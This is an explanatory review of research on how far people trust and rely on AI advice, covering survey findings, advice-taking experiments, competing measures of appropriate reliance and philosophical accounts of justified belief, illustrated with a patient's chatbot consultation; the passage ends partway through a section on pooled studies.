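# Trust in and reliance on AI outputs: the experimental evidence and what it shows about justified belief

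## What do the studies measure, and what do philosophers mean by justification?

Psychologists, economists and computer scientists run surveys and experiments to find out how far people trust advice from artificial intelligence (AI) systems, when they follow it and whether they can tell good advice from bad. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and belief, ask when a person is justified in believing an AI system's output. The two groups share much of their vocabulary, especially "trust" and "reliance", but they often mean different things by it, so readers can easily mistake a finding about what people do for one about what they may reasonably believe.

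### One patient, five questions

A patient, Marta, has had a sore and swollen calf since a long flight. She describes her symptoms to a chatbot and reads in its answer that the likely cause is a blood clot and that she should see a doctor the same day. She believes it and goes, and a scan confirms the clot.

Cases like hers are common. A quarter of US adults use chatbots to work out what is causing a symptom, according to Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026), a survey of 3,488 people. Of the 34% who use chatbots for at least one health purpose, almost all say they find the information at least somewhat helpful, but this doesn't show that it is accurate.

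One can ask five separate things about Marta.

| Question | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| Did she trust the chatbot? | Her attitude: whether she expected it to be right or to serve her well |
| Did she rely on it? | Her conduct: whether she adopted the answer or acted on it |
| Was the answer correct? | The state of her leg |
| Was the system reliable? | How often it answers questions like hers correctly |
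| Was her belief justified? | Whether it was reasonable or proper for her to hold, on some theory of what makes a belief so |

We know from the story only that Marta relied on the answer and that it was correct. She may have generally trusted the chatbot, or she may have been wary of it and believed this one answer because an aunt had once had the same problem. The chatbot may be very reliable on questions about swollen legs, or it may have been right by luck.

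Surveys also suggest that trust and reliance can differ. Gallup questioned 5,660 US adults in late 2025 for West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026). Among those who had used AI for health information in the past 30 days, 33% trusted it, 34% distrusted it and the rest did neither. Only 4% strongly trusted its accuracy, but 14% had skipped a visit to a healthcare provider because of the AI's information or advice. Some people therefore relied on AI without trusting it strongly, but the published figures do not show whether any of them lacked trust in it altogether, since everyone who skipped a visit could belong to the 33% who trusted it.

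Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, cite more direct evidence that reported trust and reliance can differ. In one cross-cultural study, people reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones but revised their judgements by about the same amount in response to either. In other studies, people said they trusted a system but did not use it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that people also rely on a system to save time, reduce their workload or explore what it can do, which partly explains the difference.

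Reliability, unlike the correctness of a single answer, is a rate over many answers, and it depends on what one counts. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave medical scenarios to 1,298 UK adults. They randomly assigned each person to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group. Some of the loss occurred because users gave the models incomplete information. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the relevant information. Users also often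 left a model's correct suggestion out of their final answer.

Those models are now old, and current ones may produce quite different percentages. But the chatbot's reliability is still distinct from Marta's reliability when she uses it.

### Questionnaires, experiments and studies at work

Researchers mostly measure trust with questionnaires. A widely cited definition treats trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she has something to lose. Everett and colleagues list scales with 3 to 40 items. Some items ask about the attitude directly ("I trust the system"). Others ask what the person thinks of the system's performance ("The system performs the task accurately") or its morals ("The system has integrity"). A high score from Marta could therefore mean that she feels confident, that she thinks the chatbot is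 accurate, or both. It would not show how accurate the chatbot was, so Everett and colleagues distinguish perceived trustworthiness from actual trustworthiness.

People's answers also depend on which kind of AI they are asked about. In a global survey they cite of 48,340 people, almost half were willing to trust AI overall, but people trusted healthcare AI more than generative AI. A chatbot that gives medical advice is arguably both, so the general figures don't reliably predict how Marta would answer.

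Reliance, on the other hand, is observable. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), a paper on explainable AI, defines it as behaviour that follows from a system's advice. The standard design for observing it is the judge-advisor system, in which the participant is the judge and the AI is the adviser. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes a typical trial. Participants read a person's profile, make a yes-or-no prediction about that person and rate their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then see the AI's prediction with an explanation, and pick out the features that the AI highlighted to show that they have read it. Finally, they make the prediction and rate their confidence again.

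The first answer helps the experimenter tell whether the AI influenced the final one. Suppose Marta takes part in such an experiment, and her final answer, like the AI's, is that a clot is likely. If that was also her first answer, the experimenter learns nothing about the AI's influence from the agreement. If she first wrote "pulled muscle" and then switched, the experimenter can reasonably attribute the switch to the advice. The experimenter also knows the correct answer, and can record whether the first answer, the advice and the final answer were each right or wrong. This gives eight possible patterns, which researchers have used to build several competing formulas for appropriate reliance.

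*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments of this kind, 20 of which used the sequence of answer, advice and revision. Twenty also recruited lay people or crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay. Seven simulated the AI instead of running a real one, which lets researchers decide in advance when the advice will be wrong. These conditions are somewhat removed from ordinary life. Marta, who had a painful leg and perhaps no guess of her own, was in a different position from a crowd worker who has just committed to a guess about a stranger.

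Workplace studies involve real stakes, but researchers have much less control than in lab experiments. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, tracked 389 radiologists and 117,063 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, at a health system that was introducing an AI tool to flag suspected clots. The radiologists rejected 30% of the tool's positive findings in the first year and 12% by the second.

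The researchers offer two explanations. The radiologists may have learned from the outcomes of flagged cases that the tool was usually right, or they may have developed automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary evidence or to stop looking for such evidence. These explanations are hard to tell apart because the tool's alert appears in the radiologist's reading queue, so there is no unaided first answer to compare with the final one. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan involved the AI, only 3.8% had another scan within 30 days that might show whether the tool or the radiologist had been right. Patient mortality stayed roughly level, which is some reassurance, but mortality is too coarse a measure to separate learning from deference.

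### Trust and mere reliance

Psychologists treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, whereas philosophers usually treat them as two ways of depending on something. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the example of a person who relies on her chair to hold her. If the chair gives way, she may be annoyed, but it would be odd for her to feel betrayed. Betrayal is a fitting response to a friend who reveals a secret. Many philosophers conclude that trust involves expecting more of the other party than satisfactory performance.

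Philosophers disagree about what trust adds to reliance. For Annette Baier, to trust someone is to count on her to act out of goodwill, rather than from fear or by accident. Katherine Hawley replaces goodwill with commitment. If a colleague misjudges quantities and regularly brings too much lunch to work, someone who eats the leftovers relies on him but does not trust him for lunch, because he never undertook to provide it. If the two make a habit of eating together and plan the next day's meal, the one who is left hungry may reasonably expect an apology. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, say these accounts all treat trust as reliance plus an "extra factor". For example, patients count on a physician to know medicine and also expect her to act in their interest.

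On such views, Marta can rely on a chatbot. Whether she can also trust it depends on whether a chatbot can have goodwill or make commitments, and many philosophers think it cannot. Karen Jones wrote in 1996 that machinery can only be relied on, but she allowed that "artificial" agents could be trusted, which leaves open whether a chatbot is mere machinery or such an agent.

Paul Faulkner's distinction between predictive and affective trust is more useful for interpreting the experiments. Predictive trust is relying on another party and believing that they will come through. If they don't, only disappointment is warranted. Affective trust adds the expectation that the other party ought to be dependable and will be for that reason. Questionnaire items about accuracy and competence fit predictive trust well. Items about integrity or sincerity are closer to Baier's notion, and people do answer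 them about machines. Everett and colleagues argue that these answers have psychological meaning even if the philosophers are right that a machine cannot be a proper object of trust. Predictive trust is enough to frame most questions about Marta's belief, although philosophers of testimony, who study how we learn from what others say, dispute whether affective trust matters there too.

### Reliabilism and internalism

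A belief is justified if it is reasonable or proper to hold, whether or not it is true. If Marta had arrived at the same true belief by sticking a pin in a list of diseases, few people would call it justified. A careful doctor may be justified in a diagnosis that turns out to be wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Justification* notes that the word can refer to right belief or to responsible belief, and the two accounts that matter most for AI outputs differ roughly in this way.

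Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if the process that formed it usually yields true beliefs. Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, gave the view its classic statement, and he meant it to explain the standards that people already use, not to prescribe better ones. Perception, memory and good reasoning pass the test, while wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation fail it. The quantity that counts is a truth ratio:

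truth ratio = true beliefs that the process produces ÷ all beliefs that the process produces

The theory sets no exact threshold. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), the ratio need not be 1, but it must exceed one half, presumably by a good deal. Justification also depends on what actually caused the belief. Suppose Marta has read that swelling in one leg after a flight suggests a clot, but believes the diagnosis only because she dreads clots. Her belief is unjustified on this view, because the good evidence she remembers played no part in producing it.

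Internalism is the view that justification depends on reasons the believer is, or can be, aware of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* describes these as reasons "available to reflection". An internalist would assess Marta's belief by asking what reasons she could give for it if she stopped to think.

The two views often agree, but they differ on a case Laurence BonJour devised in 1980. Norman has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance, but no evidence for or against the existence of such powers or that he has one. One day the power gives him the bare belief that the President is in New York City. According to simple reliabilism, this belief is justified because the process that produced it yields mostly true beliefs. BonJour thinks it plainly is not justified. On his view, as the Gifford Archives summarise it,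 it is irresponsible to accept a belief without any reason to think it true, even if a reliable process produced it.

A small change to Marta's story raises the same issue. Suppose the chatbot is right about symptoms like hers 95% of the time, but she found it by accident, has no experience of chatbots, and knows nothing about its record or how it works. She believes its answer at once. A simple reliabilist counts her belief as justified, provided she takes in the chatbot's answers accurately, but an internalist does not.

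Now suppose her doctor recommended the chatbot and it has answered her well for a year, but an undetected fault makes it wrong about legs more often than right. An internalist can call her belief justified, but a reliabilist who looks only at the chatbot's record on legs cannot. The new evil demon problem is a more extreme version, in which a demon deceives people whose experiences exactly match ours.

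Reliabilists have several replies to the case of Norman. Goldman later suggested that people keep mental lists of processes they have found reliable or unreliable, and judge a belief by which list its source, or something like it, is on. Most people regard powers like clairvoyance as bogus, so they call Norman's belief unjustified even when they know that his power works. This suggestion doesn't settle how to judge beliefs that come from chatbots, because people differ about which list chatbots belong on. Other reliabilists require evidence as well as reliability. In computational reliabilism, a recent variant, the evidence that an opaque system is reliable comes from outside its inner workings.

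Reliabilism faces a further difficulty, the generality problem. The process behind any belief can be described broadly or narrowly, and its reliability changes with the description. In Bean and colleagues' results, the success rate is about 95% if the relevant process is a model's handling of a complete description of the symptoms, but only about a third if it is a lay person's conversation with the model. The lower rate is below any threshold a reliabilist would accept.

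### What people do and what is reasonable

The findings describe what people do, which does not by itself establish what it is reasonable for them to believe, the subject of claims about justification. Everett and colleagues accept this limit for their own field, writing that evidence about when and why people trust AI does not "speak to how much people should trust AI". For example, the fall in the radiologists' rejection rate from 30% to 12% could reflect either better judgment or less care. To tell which, one needs to know how accurate the tool was and what the radiologists knew about its accuracy. Judging whether their beliefs were justified also requires a view about which of those facts matters for justification, and data from more scans would not settle that.

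The usual scoring of experiments does not measure whether a belief is justified. Researchers mostly record overreliance when a person adopts wrong advice. Someone who always follows a system that she knows to be right 95 times in 100 will therefore overrely five times, although a reliabilist and an internalist could both call her belief justified every time. Someone who follows a poor system on a whim is not counted as overrelying when the system happens to be right.

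Both sides nevertheless need facts that only studies can provide. A reliabilist needs to know how often the system errs and how often people err when they use it. An internalist needs to know what reasons users have and whether their beliefs respond to those reasons. In Marta's case, an internalist would need to know, for example, whether she would have believed the chatbot just as readily if it had told her she had pulled a muscle.

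## When does reliance on AI count as appropriate?

Most researchers who study AI advice want people to rely on it appropriately, which may mean relying on it more or less than they do now. They measure this in several ways, and the same behaviour can count as appropriate on one measure and inappropriate on another, because the measures are based on different assumptions about what a sensible person would do with advice.

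### The basic measures

When the answer is a number, researchers often use weight on advice, the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that her final estimate moves:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose Marta first puts the chance of a clot at 20%, the chatbot puts it at 80%, and she settles on 50%. She moved 30 of the 60 points toward the chatbot's estimate, so her weight on advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted it. The formula doesn't include the correct answer, so it measures how much she relied on the chatbot but not whether she should have.

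For yes-or-no questions, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two rates that do take the correct answer into account. They call them relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, but "switching rate" and "keeping rate" are easier to remember:

switching rate = wrong first answers that the person corrected by following the AI ÷ all wrong first answers that met correct advice

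keeping rate = correct first answers that the person kept ÷ all correct first answers that met wrong advice

Both rates leave out cases where the AI agrees with the person's first answer, because those cases don't show whether the AI influenced the person. Many earlier studies included them and counted how often people's final answers matched correct advice and differed from wrong advice.

The two rates are based on a widely used definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. Someone who suspects that a recommendation is wrong but accepts it to save time doesn't meet this definition, because they don't act on what they can tell. Nor does someone who overrides the AI at random and happens to hit an error, because they haven't told correct advice from incorrect. A person who met the definition perfectly would score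 1 on both rates, though Schemmer and colleagues doubt that anyone will in practice.

Neither rate alone shows whether a person can tell good advice from bad. Someone who follows the AI in a random 30% of disagreements will have a switching rate of about 0.3 and a keeping rate of about 0.7. The two rates add up to about 1 for anyone who chooses at random, so only a sum above 1 is evidence that a person can tell good advice from bad.

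In Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, participants judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Those who received advice without explanations had a switching rate of 0.30 and a keeping rate of 0.72, and the sum is only 1.01. They stuck to their first answer about 70% of the time whether the advice was right or wrong, which looks more like reluctance to switch than skill. The researchers, however, took the high keeping rate as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. In *More Isn't Always Better*, the average rates for people with a single AI adviser give similar sums of 1.08 for predicting income, 1.09 for predicting reoffending and 0.98 for predicting dating choices, although the switching rate varied from 0.36 to 0.59.

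Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a signal from noise, offers a more formal way to separate skill from willingness. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies it by treating the following of correct advice as a hit and the following of incorrect advice as a false alarm. The standard formulas are:

discrimination: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

response bias: c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

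Here z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. A d′ of 0 means no ability to tell good advice from bad, and a positive c means a tendency to reject advice whatever its quality. The hotel-review averages, a hit rate of 0.30 and a false-alarm rate of 0.28, give a d′ of about 0.04 and a c of about 0.56, so as a group these participants tended to reject advice and could barely tell good advice from bad.

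### A hundred cases

Suppose Marta answers 100 yes-or-no questions with an AI's help. The AI is right on 80, and her first answers are right on 60. Their errors are independent, so her first answer is equally likely to be right whether or not the AI is.

| | Marta right at first | Marta wrong at first |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 48 | 32 |
| AI wrong | 12 | 8 |

They disagree in 44 cases, and the AI is right in 32 of those. If Marta keeps her answer whenever the AI agrees with it, her final score depends only on her two rates:

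final score = 48 + (32 × switching rate) + (12 × keeping rate)

| What Marta does when they disagree | Switching rate | Keeping rate | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the AI | 1 | 0 | 80 |
| Never follows the AI | 0 | 1 | 60 |
| Follows half the time, at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 70 |
| Follows only when the AI is right | 1 | 1 | 92 |

If Marta cannot tell good advice from bad, she cannot use the last policy, and the best she can do is always follow the AI. Yet the usual scoring counts this as total overreliance, because she gives up a correct answer for an incorrect one in all 12 cases where she was right and the AI was wrong. If she never follows the AI, she has a perfect keeping rate but gets 20 more questions wrong than if she always follows it.

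Someone who discriminates fairly well may still not beat this policy. With a switching rate of 0.8 and a keeping rate of 0.5, Marta would discriminate far better than the participants in the experiments above, but she would score only 79.6. *Beyond AI advice* reports the same pattern. When the AI is more accurate than the person, readily accepting its advice can improve performance even for people who discriminate poorly, because following the AI corrects more errors than it introduces.

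The result depends on the gap in accuracy between Marta and the AI. If each were right in 70 cases, she would score 70 whether she always followed the AI, never followed it or chose at random. Any ability to tell better than chance which of them was right would raise her score.

Schemmer and colleagues accept the point for random errors. If an AI's mistakes have no pattern that a person could detect, they agree that one should always follow whichever party is more accurate on average. They set this case aside as too simple and design their measures for systematic errors, which people may be able to spot. But the two rates come out the same for both kinds of error, so a low keeping rate does not show whether the person missed a warning sign or there was none.

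### One behaviour, several scores

Researchers do not agree on what to count, either. Raees and Papangelis sorted their 22 experiments by the view of appropriate reliance that each one used. Ten used what they call the traditional view, ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, and two used a "dominance" view, which asks whether the technology's influence on the person did good or harm. The three views give different labels to the same eight sequences of answers:

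| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional | Schemmer and colleagues | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Not counted | Beneficial underreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial overreliance |
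| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental overreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Not counted | Detrimental underreliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

Some of these labels are odd. Correcting a mistake by taking good advice counts as "beneficial overreliance" under the dominance view, but as appropriate reliance under the traditional one. Under the traditional view, even people who ignore the AI can count as overrelying on it. If Marta ignored it in all 100 cases, her answers would still match its wrong advice in the 8 cases where both were wrong, so she would appear to have overrelied on 8 of its 20 errors, or 40%.

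The denominators also vary. Suppose again that Marta always follows the AI. She accepts all 20 of its wrong answers, so her overreliance rate is 100%. Another formula in the review divides the number of correct answers a person abandoned by the total number of initial disagreements, which makes her rate 12 ÷ 44, or 27%.

In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) define overreliance differently, as following the AI more often than it is right. Marta follows it 100% of the time and it is right 80% of the time, so she overrelies by this standard too. But if she brought her rate down to 80% by reversing 20 of its answers at random, she would get only 68 answers right. Matching the rate at which the AI is right helps only people who know which advice to reject. Schoeffer and colleagues make a similar point with an AI that is right in 7 cases out of 10. Someone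 who follows it in 7 of the 10 may get anywhere from 40% to 100% of the answers right, depending on which 7 they pick.

Sixteen of the 22 experiments reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 a measure of overreliance, 8 a measure of underreliance, 10 the switching rate and 9 the keeping rate. Raees and Papangelis conclude that researchers have not settled on common measures. Readers therefore cannot compare overreliance percentages from different studies unless they know what each is a percentage of.

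An intervention can also seem to work or fail depending on the measure used. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), example-based explanations produced a higher switching rate than explanations listing important features, but a lower keeping rate than no explanation at all. A researcher who reported only one rate could have called the examples a success or a failure, depending on which. A single combined score can mislead too. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The paper warns against taking this as evidence that people got better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice, because the effect of explanations on how often people followed the AI did not differ measurably between the two.

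### Separating how much people rely from how well

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance fails to separate two requirements. A person must know how often the AI is right overall, and must judge from the details of a case whether it is right this time. Telling people the AI's accuracy may help with the first, but the second may require better information about each case or more incentive to study it.

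Their framework begins with a definition of reliance that does not mention correctness:

reliance level = the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer, given that it differs from her own

They then compare the person with an ideal rational decision-maker, who knows how the available information relates to the correct answer, updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule and always picks whichever of the two answers has the higher expected payoff. The comparison uses four scores:

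- The baseline is the better of always following the AI and never following it.
- The benchmark is what the rational decision-maker scores when she can use the details of each case.
- The constrained benchmark is what she would score if she had to follow the AI as often as the real person did but could choose the best cases in which to do so.
- The actual score is what the real person achieved.

The gap between the benchmark and the actual score then splits into two losses:

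reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − actual score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

In Marta's 100 cases, the baseline is 80. We assume for now that the details of each case show which answer is right, so the benchmark is 92. The losses below are in points, and dividing them by 12 gives Guo and colleagues' figures.

| What Marta does when they disagree | Reliance level | Constrained benchmark | Actual score | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
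|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows | 100% | 80 | 80 | 12 | 0 |
| Follows half, at random | 50% | 82 | 70 | 10 | 12 |
| Follows 32 of the 44, at random | 73% | 92 | 74.5 | 0 | 17.5 |

When Marta follows the AI in a random 32 of 44 cases, she relies on it exactly as often as the rational decision-maker does, but she still scores worse than if she always followed it. Her whole loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. If she always followed it, her whole loss would come from relying on it too much, because she wouldn't be choosing between cases.

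Guo and colleagues used this method to reanalyse three earlier experiments. In one, Bansal and colleagues gave people law-school admission questions and advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suggested that explanations failed to help because they made people overrely on the AI. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than the rational decision-maker would have. But overreliance lowered their performance very little, and most of their shortfall from the rational decision-maker came from following the AI in the wrong cases. In the experiment on predicting re-arrest, participants who committed to an answer before seeing the advice came closer to the ideal reliance level but were slightly worse at telling when to follow the AI. The third experiment, on fake hotel reviews, used an AI so much more accurate than the participants that even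 the rational decision-maker gained little from their opinions. Guo and colleagues therefore consider it a poor test of whether people and AI can do better together than either alone.

These results depend on the benchmark, which depends on what a person could have known. The figure of 92 assumes that something in each case reveals the answer. If nothing distinguishes the 44 disagreements from one another, the rational decision-maker always follows the AI and scores 80. The benchmark then equals the baseline, and Marta loses nothing by always following the AI.

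Some cases fall in between. Suppose 10 of the 44 disagreements involve blurred images, and the AI is wrong in 8 of those 10. The rational decision-maker keeps her own answer for the blurred images and follows the AI in the other 34 cases, which gives her 48 + 30 + 8 = 86 correct answers. She still follows wrong advice 4 times, but she is right to do so because nothing in those cases could have warned her.

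Researchers seldom know which situation their participants were in. When every case is unique, as with written reviews, the data cannot show how often the AI is right about identical cases. Guo and colleagues based their main results on an upper limit that assumes the correct answer can be known from the case, and they acknowledge that this overfits the data. They also calculated a lower limit by grouping similar cases, and report that their conclusions held. It is therefore more certain that the discrimination loss was the larger of the two losses in the law-school experiment than how large it was.

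The framework is also limited to choices between the person's answer and the AI's, so it does not fit numerical estimates, for which people often settle on a value between the two. It does not show whether poor discrimination comes from misjudging the AI or oneself. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (2024) calls the definition theoretically sound but notes that it may not match what most researchers have meant by reliance.

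### Judging by outcomes or by evidence

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes two competing definitions of appropriate reliance. Under the "outcome-graded" definition, reliance is appropriate if a person accepts advice that turns out to be right and rejects advice that turns out to be wrong. Under the "strategy-graded" definition, it is appropriate if she accepts advice when the AI would be expected to outperform her and rejects it otherwise.

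They object to grading reliance by outcome for two reasons. First, nobody can know whether their reliance was appropriate until the result is in. They ask whether it was inappropriate to see the best doctor in the world if the treatment happened to go badly. Second, the grade can differ between cases that look exactly alike. Suppose two loan applications are identical in every recorded detail and the AI predicts that both borrowers will repay, but only one does. A loan officer who accepted both predictions is graded as relying appropriately in one case and inappropriately in the other, although she had the same evidence and did the same thing in both.

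In Fok and Weld's example, an unsure person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time, so accepting the AI's answer is plainly reasonable. The case for Marta's policy of always following the AI is similar but weaker. When the two disagree, the AI is right in 32 of 44 cases, or 73%. This makes its answer the better choice if she has to say yes or no, but it hardly justifies firmly believing that answer. If the AI told her that she had no clot, she might reasonably want a scan anyway.

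Fok and Weld point out that grading by strategy raises the question of what information the expectation should use. It could use the AI's general record or the details of the case. For example, an automatic camera usually sets the exposure well but errs on snowy landscapes, so experienced photographers override it there. The expectation could also use the answer itself. If an AI rarely raises false alarms, one might check its negative findings more closely than its positive ones.

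Reliabilists and internalists would answer this question differently, since only internalists limit the expectation to what the person could be aware of. In the hotel-review experiment, the AI was right about 86% of reviews in general, but the researchers chose the 16 test reviews so that it would be right about only half. They did not tell participants its accuracy, but suppose one participant had known the 86% figure and followed every recommendation. She would have scored 50%, slightly below the 55.5% that the no-explanation group averaged before seeing any advice. By an outcome measure, she would have relied on the AI far too much, but an internalist could say that she did just what her evidence supported. A reliabilist would first have to decide whether the relevant record was the one for hotel reviews in general or the one for those 16, which is the generality problem again.

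Outcome scores are still useful. Schoeffer and colleagues observe that policymakers often want a person to check an AI's decisions so that someone will override the wrong ones. Suppose a clinic employs Marta to do this. If she always follows the AI, the clinic gets 80 correct decisions out of 100, the same as it would without her. Her keeping rate of 0 correctly shows that she caught none of the 12 errors that her own first answers would have avoided. The clinic needs to know this even if she behaved reasonably, because it may be relying on her to catch the AI's errors.

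Outcome scores are therefore useful for evaluating an oversight arrangement, but not for judging the person in it. We could conclude from a low keeping rate that Marta was careless or credulous only if we also showed that she could have recognized the AI's errors from something in those 12 cases, such as a blurred image.

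## Do people trust AI advice more or less than human advice?

Whether people prefer AI or human advice depends on the question, and partly on whether they have seen the algorithm make mistakes. In surveys, only a minority say they trust AI answers, yet in many experiments people give the same advice more weight when they think an algorithm produced it.

### What people say in surveys

For the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries: Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US. On average, 29% said they trusted ChatGPT, compared with 18% for Gemini and 12% each for Copilot and Meta AI. Most other systems scored below 10%, mainly because few people had heard of them, so a low figure doesn't necessarily mean distrust. More people trusted ChatGPT than distrusted it in most of the countries, but not in the UK.

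Use of generative AI has grown despite low trust. Weekly use in the six countries rose from 18% to 34% in a year, according to *Generative AI and news report 2025*. In the institute's next survey, which covered nine countries, 38% of respondents had used generative AI to get information in the past week, but only 12% were comfortable with news made entirely by AI (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news*).

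*Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that about half used chatbots and roughly a quarter used them daily. Yet more people expected AI to affect them and society negatively than positively. These answers concern AI's effects, and someone who fears for her job or privacy can still think a chatbot's answers are accurate.

People who trust chatbots tend to use them more. Across the 48 countries in the Reuters Institute's latest *Digital News Report*, about 20% of people trust chatbots' answers, according to *2026 Digital News Report* (2026), a summary by the Serbian journalists' association NUNS. Among those who actively use chatbots for news, 44% trust AI-generated news, as The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* reports. The UK has the lowest trust of any country, at 6%. It also has the lowest use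 of chatbots for news, at 4%, according to The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026).

These figures don't show whether trust leads to use or use builds trust. More than half of the active users did not say they trusted AI-generated news. Convenience may explain some of their use. Pew Research Center (2026) found that people who get health information from chatbots are more likely to call them convenient than accurate.

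### Seeing an algorithm err

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies comparing human forecasts with those of statistical formulas and concluded that the formulas did better. A later analysis of 136 studies put their average advantage at about 10%. Many experts still preferred their own judgment. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) proposed that this is partly because people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake.

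They tested this in five studies with 2,367 participants in all. In the first, participants played a business-school admissions officer and forecast how real applicants had later performed, as a percentile of their class. The researchers told them that a statistical model would make forecasts from the same information. They then randomly assigned participants to one of four groups, which differed in what they did before the main task:

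- One group saw 15 of the model's forecasts and the true results.
- Another made 15 forecasts of their own and saw the true results.
- A third did both.
- The control group did neither.

Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus for the next 10 applicants. The bonus was a dollar for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth. In two of the other studies, participants instead ranked US states by number of airline passengers, and their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. In another study, participants chose between the model's forecasts and a different person's.

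The model was more accurate than people in every study. But in all four studies that varied what participants saw, those who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. Seeing the human forecaster err did not significantly reduce bets on the human. Of the participants who saw both forecasters, 83% saw the model do better. Even these participants were less likely to bet on the model than people who had never seen it perform, although in one of the four studies this difference could be due to chance.

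Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) later found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. This suggests that people in the earlier studies may have objected partly to giving up control.

### The same advice under two labels

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) studied how people respond to an algorithm's advice before they have seen its results. Participants revised an estimate after receiving advice. Everyone in a given task received the same advice, an average of other people's estimates, but some read that it came from people and others that it came from an algorithm. Both descriptions were true, because averaging is a simple algorithm.

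The table gives the average weight on advice, or how far toward it people moved:

| Task | Advice labelled as human | Advice labelled as algorithmic |
|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's weight from a photograph | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Predict songs' positions in the charts | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Predict how one person would rate another as a date | 0.26 | 0.38 |

Participants in all three tasks gave advice more weight when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm than when it was labeled as coming from a person. Logg and colleagues asked 119 academic researchers to predict the results of the dating task, and on average the researchers expected the opposite.

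In another experiment, Logg and colleagues reused the airline task but gave participants no information about past performance. When the alternative was another participant's forecast, 88% bet on the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own forecast. Some apparent distrust of algorithms is therefore people favoring their own opinions, which also limits how much they listen to each other. In earlier research, people typically moved their estimates only 30–35% of the way toward the advice they received.

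The two papers are compatible, although other researchers often cite the first as evidence that people avoid algorithms in general. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the earlier studies who had seen no forecasts either preferred the model or were indifferent. People seem fairly willing to use an algorithm at first, and less willing after they see it err.

Expertise also affects how people use advice. When 70 US national security professionals received the same advice as lay people, they gave it little weight whether it was labelled as coming from an algorithm or from humans. When the advice was labelled as algorithmic, their forecasts were less accurate than lay people's, but this result rests on only three forecasts.

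### Pooling the studies

Many later studies also found that people prefer AI for some tasks and humans for others. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) pooled 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It sorts decisions by whether people see AI as more capable than humans at the task and whether they think the task requires personalisation, meaning attention to their individual circumstances.

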